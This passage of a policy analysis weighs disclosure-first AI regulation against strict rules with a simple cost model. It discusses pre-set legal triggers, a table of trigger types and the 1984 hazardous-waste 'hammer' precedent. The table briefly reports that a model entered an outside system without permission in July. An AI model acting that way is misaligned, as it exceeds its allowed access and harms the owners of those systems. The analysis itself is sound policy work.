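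Kapoor and colleagues' position mainly implies a lower h, and their emphasis on withstanding harm implies a lower L as well. If better defences halved L to 500, disclosure first would cost about 40 even in its worst case, against 72 for strict rules. Investment in biosecurity and computer defence is therefore partly a substitute for strict regulation. Anthropic's framework also proposes such investment, so the two sides could pursue it together while they argue about the rest.

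It is too early to say much about q. Politicians have so far responded mostly to incidents that became public outside SB 53, so q looks moderate at best for disclosure laws alone, but higher if voluntary disclosures and press reports also count.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A legislature can raise q directly by passing the second law together with the first, in a statute that requires disclosure now and states which event would bring stricter rules into force. In the model, raising q from 0.3 to 0.8 when h is 0.3 cuts the cost of disclosure first from 79 to 44. Triggers can also be set off by mistake. A 20 percent chance of imposing strict rules when there was no danger would add 0.9 × 0.2 × 80, or about 14, for a total of 58, still less than the 72 for strict rules. But a trigger doesn't help if harm comes before it. With h above 0.72, disclosure first costs more than strict rules even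 if q is 1.

Anthropic used triggers in the economic proposals it published alongside its safety framework. According to The Decoder, measures such as wage insurance would start when unemployment reached around 5 percent, support would expand at around 10 percent, and policymakers would consider new taxes and basic income if unemployment rose above historic highs. Government statisticians measure unemployment every month, and no company can change the figure by changing its own tests. There is no comparable measure of danger from AI, which may be why the safety framework suggests only that policymakers revisit their choice later.

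Three kinds of trigger seem feasible:

| Trigger for stricter rules | Reached by early December 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model has a listed dangerous ability | Probably, for cyberattacks: in August OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a critical threshold | Tests age, and the developer often runs them |
| A model enters an outside system without permission | Yes, in July | A developer that does not search its logs has nothing to report |
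| A fixed date arrives | No; Illinois's audits, for example, start in 2028 | The date may be too late, or may come without any danger |

Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles a repeated version of the first kind, because companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. The incident trigger is the easiest to define and would already have brought stricter rules into force. It should cover incidents revealed by victims or journalists, so that a company could not avoid it by keeping quiet. It would also need a much broader definition than California's "critical safety incident".

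In 1984 Congress, impatient with the EPA's slow work on hazardous waste, banned companies from putting untreated waste into the ground after a series of fixed dates, unless the agency had issued treatment standards by then. These provisions, which lawyers called hammers, gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last of them in May 1990, just as the final deadline arrived. A similar AI law could require a licensed evaluator's approval for new frontier models released from 2028 onward, unless a federal agency had issued its own testing standard first. Developers who now benefit from the lack of good tests would then have a reason to help create them.

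Legislators can still postpone a deadline, as Colorado did in 2025 before its law against algorithmic discrimination took effect. A postponement at least requires a public vote, whereas under a law with no trigger, legislators can avoid stricter rules by doing nothing.

A legislature could also do the reverse, adopting strict rules now that lapse after two years unless independent testers have found a serious danger. If that cut C from 80 to 30, strict rules would cost 27, close to the 24 that disclosure first costs in its best case. The saving depends on the rules lapsing on schedule, and approval regimes are hard to undo.
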